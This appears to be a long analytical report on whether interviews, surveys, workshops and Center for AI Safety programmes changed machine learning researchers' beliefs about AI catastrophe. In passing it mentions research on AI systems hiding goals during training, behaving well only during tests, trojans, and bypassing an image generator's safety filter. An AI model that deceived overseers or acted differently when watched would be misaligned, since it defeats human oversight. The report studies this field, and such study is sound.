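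Technical openings went better. He might say that machine learning systems fail on out-of-distribution inputs, and that this could cause trouble once the systems are very powerful. Or he would ask people to consider how good GPT-3 was, imagine a similar system ten years later, and think about what could go wrong if nobody understood it. This usually produced what he called an "Oh shit, someone should work on this" reaction. People also took a paper more seriously than a blog post, even if no journal had reviewed the paper.

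Most listeners found deliberate harm, such as a state using AI for surveillance, far more plausible than a system going wrong by itself. Many assumed that AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars. After some discussion, they usually agreed that unintended failures were less far-fetched than they had first sounded.

Hobbhahn judged his own pitch from memory and had no comparison group. He believed the conversations had become easier over three years, but acknowledged that he might have improved, gained credibility as a doctoral student or lowered his standards. His advice about existential risk also may not hold for every audience. A commenter who had raised AI safety with 30 to 50 academics over six years agreed with almost all of the essay, but found conservative academics quite responsive to arguments about existential risk.

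### What changes beliefs

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 of 97 participants who had not yet agreed to share their transcripts, mainly to ask for permission. Eighty-two replied, and 42 of them (51 per cent) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

The question allowed only yes or no, so it is unclear which beliefs had changed among the 42 people who said yes, or in which direction. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument during the interview, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of those who had not accepted it. Some of the second group may have been persuaded later, while others may have understood better why they disagreed or just found the hour interesting. Respondents were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, and "yes" was the friendlier answer.

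During the interviews, Gates asked some people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 said yes. The share would be lower across the whole sample, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, particularly those who seemed frustrated. The answers do seem meaningful, since people who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Some people visibly shifted on whether AGI would ever happen. Of 30 who said at some point that it never would, nine also gave an estimate of when it might, though only two of those put it within 50 years.

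Field (2025) ran a randomised comparison for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and receiving 111 responses, about 10 per cent. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short excerpt that the survey software picked at random, and rated the statements again.

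Three of the four excerpts were warnings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which the pilot had also used; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is older and mostly concerns other technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about blocking the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

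Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The warnings produced much the same response as the *Wired* article. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but their beliefs hardly changed. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from a graph.

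The experiment makes it unlikely that five minutes with a good essay turns a large share of sceptical researchers into worried ones, but it doesn't show that reading has no effect. Only 87 people got past the excerpt, or about 22 for each text. Given how much answers varied on the five-point scale, two groups of 22 would have to differ by roughly 0.7 of a point after reading for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after can detect a smaller difference, but it could still easily miss a modest effect.

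Field suggests that opinions are hard to change because people hold them in groups. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a badly behaved AI. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these groups of beliefs "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". If people do hold beliefs in these groups, an essay that rebuts one belief leaves the others in place to support it. For example, a reader who learns that a system might resist being switched off can reply that a tool doesn't resist anything. But the evidence is correlations between answers, and Field drew links for correlations as low as 0.25. Some beliefs tend to go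 together, but many respondents could hold a mixture.

Before the reading, 77 per cent of the survey's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

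A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, and keeps reading people who put it at 50, can reasonably think the risk overstated and still want somebody to work on it. "Should be concerned" is also a mild demand, especially when it applies to researchers in general. Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. One wrote that the danger came from slow harms to society, such as fake news and rising inequality, and thought the fixation on rogue AI a misconception. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Together, the answers suggest that respondents supported safety work without being persuaded that catastrophe was likely, but they can't establish this because neither statement was about how likely a catastrophe is.

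Field's preferred explanation for the scepticism is unfamiliarity. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind the instrumental argument in Gates's interviews. In the body of the paper, however, 21 per cent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard the term must be higher still. Many respondents were unfamiliar with the concept, but fewer than the abstract suggests.

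Respondents who knew the safety literature better worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the survey included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry more than most. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly related to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers). And if lack of exposure were the main obstacle, the excerpts would probably have had more effect, although five minutes is not much exposure.

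A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a clearer shift. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

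Most of the people who changed their estimates were new to the subject. Of the 15 who had previously heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This is consistent with first opinions being easier to change than considered ones.

The audience, however, was nothing like a sample of machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind, and 13 were retired. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and came in thinking the odds were about even. The second survey came right after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move curious people a little, at least immediately afterward.

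### Who is receptive, and what they say would change their minds

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for traits that predicted how such a conversation would go, and gave up on publishing the full reasoning, but did find some patterns. Believing that AGI will happen was nearly a prerequisite for concern, and people who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. Those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic, as in Field's survey.

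More surprisingly, researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written, and tended to work at better-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Gates did not correct for the number of relationships tested, and with so many tests, some will appear by chance. Inference and reinforcement learning looked like more promising subfields than computer vision, but Gates called the analyses by subfield "chaotic". Nothing known about a person beforehand reliably predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

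In Hobbhahn's experience, seniority had roughly the reverse effect. Bachelor's and master's students listened most readily, while postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. He suggested that senior people had more status that depended on their current field and had seen earlier waves of AI hype collapse. But he had spoken to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued. Professors may also have spoken more freely to a doctoral student at a poster than to someone who had booked an hour for an interview. The results of the 2022 AI Impacts survey were in line with Hobbhahn's experience.

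By 2025 researchers' concern seemed to depend more on where they worked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviews covered danger, whereas two earlier interview studies of the subject, with eight and five researchers, had focused on forecasts and bottlenecks. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry, similar to one I. J. Good raised in 1965, is that systems that improve AI could also speed up every other risk. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics.

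These 25 participants aren't a representative sample of the profession. The team invited 182 people, found some of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and reached ten through personal recommendations and contacts from MATS, the safety training programme. Nobody recorded what the participants had thought in 2022, so the study doesn't measure whether any of them changed their minds.

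It does contain accounts of why people at AI companies take the subject seriously, and these accounts have little to do with essays. One researcher who had left such a company attributed this to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the companies could remember what systems had been like two years earlier, and which objections from that time had since proved false. Company researchers also said that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. An academic, by contrast, said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Sceptics among them added that companies have investors to impress.

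Field and colleagues also asked people which milestones they expected to see and what evidence would considerably change their view. Almost all the answers described things they could observe. Participants most often mentioned coding ability, such as a system that writes 10,000 correct lines of code or works for many hours unaided. Five mentioned a concrete demonstration, such as the discovery of a new algorithm. The question was about the automation of research, and people may be wrong about what would change their minds. Still, the answers match the demand for empirical evidence in the pilot and Hobbhahn's impression that better systems had made his job easier. If researchers change their minds mainly because of what they see systems do, some of those who became worried after 2022 might have done so whatever arguments they had heard.

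### From belief to work

Twelve of the 82 people who answered Gates's follow-up (15 per cent) said the interview had led them to take some new action at work. The follow-up had no question about what the action was. Some respondents volunteered a note, but it is hard to say how many of the 12 had done anything as substantial as starting a project.

Researchers who called the alignment argument valid were about as likely to say no to working on alignment as those who did not. Among the 50 people who answered questions on both, the figures were 68 and 69 per cent. Gates asked 55 people, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three others were already doing so. The figure of 13 out of 55 probably overstates interest among researchers generally, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments or thought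 AGI would never come, and asked it more often in later interviews.

Stated interest was also a poor predictor of action. None of the 13 people who were potentially interested in alignment work later reported doing anything new, and all 12 who did had either said no to such work or given no answer. With so few people, this could be chance, or the actions may have been small ones that didn't require changing fields, such as taking more care over a decision or passing something on to a colleague.

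The people who declined to work on alignment usually had other research priorities or felt that it wasn't their problem. Some first wanted examples of these failures in current systems. Those who were interested wanted to learn more, and to have a specific research question or some incentive. Gates came to suspect that many interviewees had understood the question more narrowly than intended, as asking whether they had enough freedom in their current job to add an alignment project close to their existing work. General philosophical ideas were little help in finding such a project, but a concrete problem in their own subfield might be, and *Concrete Problems* had offered roughly that in 2016.

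Hobbhahn had learned to make the same offer, suggesting reward design to people in reinforcement learning and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to people who worked on neural networks. They were often keen to contribute, but many preferred to make their existing topic sound like AI safety rather than change it. Hobbhahn admitted he had once done this himself. He didn't think they were dishonest. Doctoral students need publications, and safety was a risky subject for an academic career. Even people who agreed that the problem was very big and knew they could help "rarely change their actions".

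He did know of people who had entered AI safety because of conversations with him. In a later comment on his essay, after a year of talking more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society than to academics, he wrote that people had become much more receptive. More of them than he expected were spreading the message or meaningfully changing what they did, though he guessed they were still fewer than one in ten.

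This makes the effect of the engineering framing hard to judge from the outside. A researcher is most likely to take up a safety problem that is close to her existing work, and she can do so by rewriting the introduction to her next paper. She will then look like a recruit whether or not her beliefs have changed. None of these studies followed people for long enough to tell the difference, and the longest follow-up, Gates's, was under six months.

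## Did the Center for AI Safety's programs spread concern about catastrophe?

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks helped to found, began running workshops, prizes and courses for people in machine learning, and it later gave researchers free computing power. Most of these programmes offered engineering problems of the kind that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016. The center often added an explicit argument connecting the engineering to existential risk, whereas Amodei and colleagues had left extinction out. If researchers who come for the engineering tend to end up worried about catastrophe, some of them should have passed through these programmes. However, the center published very little about participants' beliefs, though it published a good deal about their work.

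### A plan that did not depend on belief

Hendrycks explained his reasoning in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He argued that making machine learning systems safe requires a rapid build-up of small improvements, more than "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce. The field therefore had to grow, and he thought it would fail to if its members ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people working on problems, such as adversarial examples, that matter both now and later. He wanted it to welcome very able researchers who did not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. In the *NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* issue of his own ML Safety Newsletter, he described the newsletter as part of a larger community-building effort and said it should be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

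Hendrycks seems to have been concerned about catastrophe before he took up robustness, but his plan needs recruits to write papers and works whether or not they come to agree with him. The center calls this work ML safety, which covers robustness, monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment and "systemic safety" (using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks).

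Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, supplied the connection to extinction. They borrowed a formula from industrial safety:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), being built further from the town (less exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment research makes the system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety works on all three. A researcher who has only made image classifiers harder to fool can therefore find her own subject, robustness, in an equation about the survival of humanity.

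In a second version, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide the product by our "ability to cope". Nobody recovers from extinction, so the divisor is zero, and they conclude that the risk is limitless. This is more rhetoric than mathematics, because they have already explained that the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. They are restrained about probability, however. They say that people often think existential risk from AI is unlikely, and they mention single-digit percentage estimates for the next century. A researcher could accept the framework and still think catastrophe unlikely.

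### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet to help researchers apply these ideas to their own papers. Seven of its 15 questions need written answers, and the other eight are boxes to tick.

The author first explains how the work is meant to reduce existential risk. She lists the dangers it affects directly, such as deception or power-seeking by an AI, and the factors it affects indirectly, such as the cost of safety features. She then describes a future scenario in which the research could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life", or, if she can't think of one, she may describe one in which it would be highly beneficial. Four boxes cover possible weaknesses: fragile results, a task at which no practical system could do much better than people, dependence on human reliability, and a large loss of capability or profit.

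The next six questions are about whether the work makes AI safer or just more capable. The two are easy to confuse because smarter models often score better on safety tests. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher can raise a safety score by building a better classifier, which the rest of the field was going to do anyway. The author must argue that her work improves safety more than general capabilities, and must name a way it could bring the danger closer. She can use the last question to express doubts.

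Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a well-known robustness paper by other researchers. That paper's method is adversarial training. During training, a simulated attacker alters each image, within a small limit, in whatever way makes the network do worst, and the network learns from the altered images. In condensed form, the sheet looks like this:

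| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| How does it reduce existential risk? | A powerful AI will look for flaws in its objective as an attacker looks for flaws in a classifier, so robust objectives are harder to exploit |
| Direct effects | Less gaming of flawed objectives |
| Indirect effects | Cheaper safety features, monitoring tools that are harder to fool, a better safety culture |
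| What is at stake? | An AI with great power over human lives could satisfy its stated objective in a way nobody wanted, with catastrophic results |
| Weaknesses ticked | Systems are unlikely to do much better than people at the task; the method trades off against capability or economic value |
| Why does it help safety more than capabilities? | It lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive |
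| How could it bring danger closer? | The paper itself doesn't, but related methods have improved language models |
| Other doubts | Few real image classifiers use the method because of its costs, which may fall |

The answers depend on an analogy between an attacker who fools an image classifier and a robot that games a reward computed by a neural network. Adversarial training might make the reward network harder to fool. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the paper's way of measuring small changes to an image may be irrelevant to objectives, in which case the method would need a different measure. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if future AIs pursue learned objectives and a method for photographs carries over to those objectives.

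The sheet has no question about how likely the author thinks a catastrophe is, or whether she worries about one. Hendrycks and Mazeika could complete it for a paper they had not written, without knowing its authors' opinions. A robustness researcher who finds the subject silly could also complete it for her own paper. Writing a scenario of mass death might make some authors take the idea more seriously, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

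### Fifty thousand dollars for an argument

The center soon offered money for such analyses. On 9 December 2022 it held the ML Safety Workshop at the NeurIPS conference, where workshops are small meetings that run alongside the main programme and have their own calls for papers. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk.

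The prizes totaled $100,000. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, half would go to the best papers and half to papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. To win a prize from the second half, authors had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or existing strategies for reducing it.

These terms rewarded an analysis of existential risk but didn't require one, so a researcher could submit a paper on robustness that left out extinction and still compete for a best-paper prize. The prize money also makes the analyses poor evidence of belief. An author who added an appendix on existential risk may have been worried, or may have thought a page of writing was worth a chance at several thousand dollars.

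It is unclear how many papers included an analysis or who all the winners were. One best-paper award went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Their paper addressed the problem of the robot and the vase by showing how a penalty for changing the world too much can stop a reinforcement learning system from causing side effects while it still completes its task. We can't tell from the award whether they discussed catastrophe, since the best-paper prizes didn't depend on it.

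At least one of the four, Skalse, had met the argument for catastrophe well before the workshop and probably took it seriously. He co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite. The paper concerns systems that acquire goals their designers did not choose, and that may hide those goals during training. The earlier views of his three colleagues are harder to establish.

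Some of the other papers would fit in an ordinary machine learning workshop. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a news round-up from the week of the workshop, describes work on bypassing an image generator's safety filter, on attacks against language models that detect malware, and on separating inputs that are unlike the training data from inputs a model can't handle. Others came from the alignment tradition, including one that found that debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AIs cleverer than themselves, did not help people answer questions better.

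One project could belong to either group. It altered a network so that a common tool for seeing what the network has learned gave misleading pictures. According to the round-up, this might matter if an AGI tried to deceive its creators, but an engineer could just as well read it as a warning that the tool is unreliable. The workshop clearly brought both kinds of researcher together, but a shared poster session is weak evidence that either persuaded the other.

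### Free computing power

The center's largest offer to researchers was free use of a cluster of 80 A100s, powerful chips for training and running AI models. Access is free because university researchers often can't afford to experiment on large models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster*.

The Center for AI Safety's terms of use for its cluster restrict the subject of the research. Staff must approve each project in advance, and the project must focus on ML safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* serves as a list of suitable topics, but researchers may propose others if they justify their effect on ML safety. The center was particularly interested in the adversarial robustness of language models and in transparency, which means making models easier to understand. Anyone who uses the cluster for an unapproved project risks suspension.

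The rules exclude work that improves general capabilities, even when it also improves safety as a by-product. The second part of the X-Risk Sheet makes the same distinction. But the rules do not require applicants to mention catastrophe, and the center does not claim that they agree with it. It asks them to state in their papers that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the sponsor's.

The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported in its annual review that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, including 77 papers that year. The 16 professors it lists as collaborators include specialists in computer security, computer vision and language. The supported papers include one on detecting malicious Android apps and another on measuring whether language models are aware of their own situation, an ability a model would need to behave well only during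 tests. Neel Nanda, who knew the arguments about AI risk long before the cluster existed, co-wrote *Copy Suppression*. A few titles, such as *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, sound more like ordinary performance improvements than safety work.

The cluster is good evidence that many academics will work on safety topics when someone provides the hardware. Some would have done the same research anyway, and researchers who needed chips had a reason to present borderline projects as safety work. A security researcher who used the cluster to study malware may have had no opinion about extinction before or after.

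### What the ML Safety Scholars came to think

ML Safety Scholars is the only one of the center's programmes with published evidence about opinions. The center ran the course online in the summer of 2022 for undergraduates and recent graduates. More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. Over ten weeks they studied machine learning, then deep learning, then ML safety, with an optional project at the end. Those who finished everything received $4,500.

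Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, surveyed its 63 graduates. Forty-four said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The other 18 presumably changed their views little. The survey was anonymous, and everyone answered because it was required for their final payment, so the results were not skewed by enthusiasts being more likely to reply than sceptics.

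However, 90 per cent of the graduates had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the course. Woodside advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups. Two thirds of the graduates had already read a book on AI safety, and 29 per cent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. About six of the 63 graduates were new to these ideas. Even if all six were among the 44 who came to think safety more important, the other 38 had encountered the ideas before the course.

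Some of the 38 may still be converts, because a student who had once gone to a talk with little interest in the subject counts as having had contact. But the survey can't distinguish converts from students who arrived worried and became more so, and the advertising makes the second kind of student more likely.

The answers also leave out the 41 students who dropped out, about two for every three who graduated. If none of them changed their minds, the share who came to think safety more important falls from 70 per cent of graduates to 42 per cent of everyone who started. Their stated reasons for leaving had little to do with the arguments about AI risk. Thirteen mentioned personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, eight found the course harder or longer than they expected, and eight had plagiarised. (Students could give more than one reason.) Still,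 a student who finds the case for AI risk unconvincing may well decide to spend her time on other things, and one who believes it has more reason to put up with 30 or 40 hours of work a week.

A student could also come to think the problem "more important" without thinking catastrophe more likely. She could put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent throughout and change her mind because so few people work on the problem, or because she had learned enough mathematics to see why it was hard. She might also have had the safety of self-driving cars in mind rather than catastrophe. Woodside did ask graduates about existential risk, and tested whether those who put it above 50 per cent differed from the rest by gender, year of study or region. But he asked at the end, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could match the replies to what the same students had thought in the spring.

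The course was also not a clean test of whether engineering work leads people to worry about catastrophe, because students did weekly readings that argued directly for the danger, such as Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, alongside programming exercises. They could also attend talks by Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky. Woodside reports that students mostly liked these readings, although Carlsmith's talk had ranked last when Gates and Burns tested it on conference authors. The difference is probably partly because the course recruited students through effective altruism forums. Woodside later thought he should have included more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace.

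According to the survey, a summer of technical work and direct argument strengthened the commitment of many students who already knew the subject. One of them praised the center for producing people "excited about working on saving the universe and doing it pragmatically". The course left others less keen to do safety research, and Woodside thought this was not a bad outcome if they had discovered that it did not suit them.

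### What the center counted as success

In July 2023 the center released models that estimated how much good its programmes did for each dollar. They contain no measure of belief. The unit is a "quality-adjusted research year", or QARY: one year of work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the value of one participant as

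QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The value of s depends on the kind of researcher (1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, 0.1 for a doctoral student or an engineer), and a is ability. Inside the integral, h is time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity, d is a discount for later work and q is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

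In a simple case from the same analysis, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who will start research in two years and continue until year 60. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness (r = 1) instead of something irrelevant to safety (r = 0). Ignoring discounts, it is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total. The full models discount future research by 20 per cent a year, so a year of research eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate, is worth about a sixth as much as a year of research today.

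Motives matter in this scheme only if they change what people do. A student's work becomes ten times as valuable if she moves from robustness to trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a network), even if she is indifferent to extinction, but gains no value if she comes to fear extinction and keeps her old topic. The center gave robustness research a weight of 1 and research on stopping AIs from seeking power a weight of 100. The robustness work that was easiest to offer an ordinary engineer therefore counted for a hundredth as much as work on a problem that mainly worries people who expect very capable AI.

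The models for working researchers make one assumption about motive, that prize money attracts entrants. In the model of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2022, the number of entrants depends on how much each can expect to win. The model also assumes that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already doing relevant trojan research and that the other half worked on topics with a relevance of only 0.1, which gives an average of 5.05. After the competition, 2 per cent of their research moves to trojans and the average rises to 5.15. That could mean that everyone changed slightly or that one person in fifty changed completely, and the model's result is the same either way.

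| Programme | Cost | Benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS 2022 workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

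ML Safety Scholars did badly, mostly because of the model's assumption that the course only slightly changed the relevance of its students' later research. That would make sense if many of them were already heading into safety. By then, the center had replaced the course with Intro to ML Safety, a training programme it expected to be more cost-effective.

The center thought it plausible that writing an analysis of existential risk, together with the usual effects of attending the workshop, would move entrants' later research slightly towards more relevant topics. This assumption, which was not based on any measurement, is the closest the center came to estimating whether the prize for such analyses worked. The model also predicted that the workshop would achieve about twice as much per dollar with $75,000 less in prize money.

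*Cost-effectiveness of student programs* describes its inputs as mostly "first-pass guesses", which people usually supplied after a moment's thought and the modellers then adjusted for consistency. Switching between two plausible opinions about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated value a thousandfold. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from the center's own opinions. Another could not find where the code included the tenfold advantage in ability that the model gave an excellent scientist.

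The estimate for the social event drew particular doubt. In the model, this $5,200 gathering has more than 20 times the benefit of a ten-week course. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the guests were already researchers and the students might never become researchers. But a reader who examined the code calculated that the model assumed a benefit of about half a QARY per guest, and found this surprising for a party. The modellers recommended a better method for future evaluations, comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who had not taken part. This would show whether participants changed topics, but not whether they changed their beliefs.

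### Changes since 2023

The center has since put more effort into making the case for severe risk directly, including to people who don't build AI. It published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in December 2024, and 240 people took part in an online course based on it. The center's *CAIS Field Building* describes the material as non-technical and covering why many experts fear severe harm to society. People who take the course encounter the argument about catastrophe without first spending weeks on deep learning.

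The center also moved into politics through its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. More than 70 academic researchers supported the bill, according to the center. Backing a bill takes more commitment than accepting free computing time, so their support is somewhat better evidence of worry, but the center does not say whether any of them had used its programmes.

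Engineering remained a large part of the work. The SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new ways to measure AI safety, and 120 researchers registered. At NeurIPS in December 2024, the center ran a workshop on AI agents, which received 51 submissions and accepted 34. Meanwhile, the center's researchers had become more critical of the field they were helping to build. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", they argued that most tests of language models, including many safety tests, largely track general capability. If they are right, a researcher can do well on safety benchmarks and contribute little beyond what ordinary progress would have brought.

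The center's annual review for 2024 measures field-building by the number of papers, citations, participants and newsletter subscribers. By December 2025 the center listed the 2022 workshop, the trojan competition and its 2023 statement on extinction risk as past projects. It has stopped taking new applications from outside researchers to use the cluster.

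## Do AI researchers who support safety work also expect catastrophe?

The Center for AI Safety published very little about what its participants believed, but other groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers about their beliefs. The two most relevant questions are whether AI safety research should get more priority and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

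A researcher may support more safety work without expecting catastrophe. For example, they may want it because medical software misreads scans, and give no thought to extinction.

### What "AI safety research" meant in the questionnaires

In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts defined AI safety research as any AI research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks" rather than at making systems more capable. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reproduce the definition and its examples in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The examples were work on making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks. A respondent who saw no value in research on existential risks could still want more safety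 research because of the other three examples.

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They consulted people working in AI safety and wrote a new definition of safety research as work that makes systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Their examples no longer included existential risk, and were instead making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to distributional shift or adversarial inputs, and making a system's behaviour match what its operator really intends.

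Sixty-eight per cent of these respondents wanted safety research prioritised more. A researcher who had spent a year on adversarial examples would have recognised her own subject in the second example, and few researchers think their own subject is overfunded. AI Impacts got almost the same result in 2022, 69 per cent. It was probably still using its 2016 definition, since it kept most of its questions unchanged. If so, mentioning existential risk made hardly any difference to support.

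The 2019 survey also gives some idea of the dangers respondents had in mind. Zhang and colleagues listed 13 issues and asked each person to rate five of them for importance over the next ten years. None mentioned extinction. The closest was a critical failure of AI systems, with a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash as examples. Researchers rated critical failures and the safety of driverless cars slightly higher than the American public did, but gave less importance to making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", the broadest item on the list.

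### Support rose first and the risk estimate later

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | Want safety research prioritised more | Median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Answers to other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
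| 2016 | 352 | 49% | Not asked | Median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% | Median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, 10% for extinction or disempowerment through failure to control AI |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 70% | 5% | Medians of 5%, 5% and 10% on three related questions |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 10% | Mean of 18.2% across three wordings |

The 2016 and 2022 results come from a summary by Katja Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts for the 2023 level of support, and Kestin and Soares give that year's median for extinction or disempowerment. The 2024 results come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 level of support as 47 per cent in their full article but 49 per cent in a later summary.

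Support rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, so growing fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the rise in support. Safety may have become a more familiar and respectable subject, or researchers may have seen more failures as companies put AI systems to use. From 2022 to 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled, while support rose by only three points.

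The comparison has a weakness, because AI Impacts asked whether safety research should get more priority than it currently does, and the amount of safety research grew a great deal over these years. A researcher who answered "more" in both 2016 and 2024 was asking for a larger field the second time.

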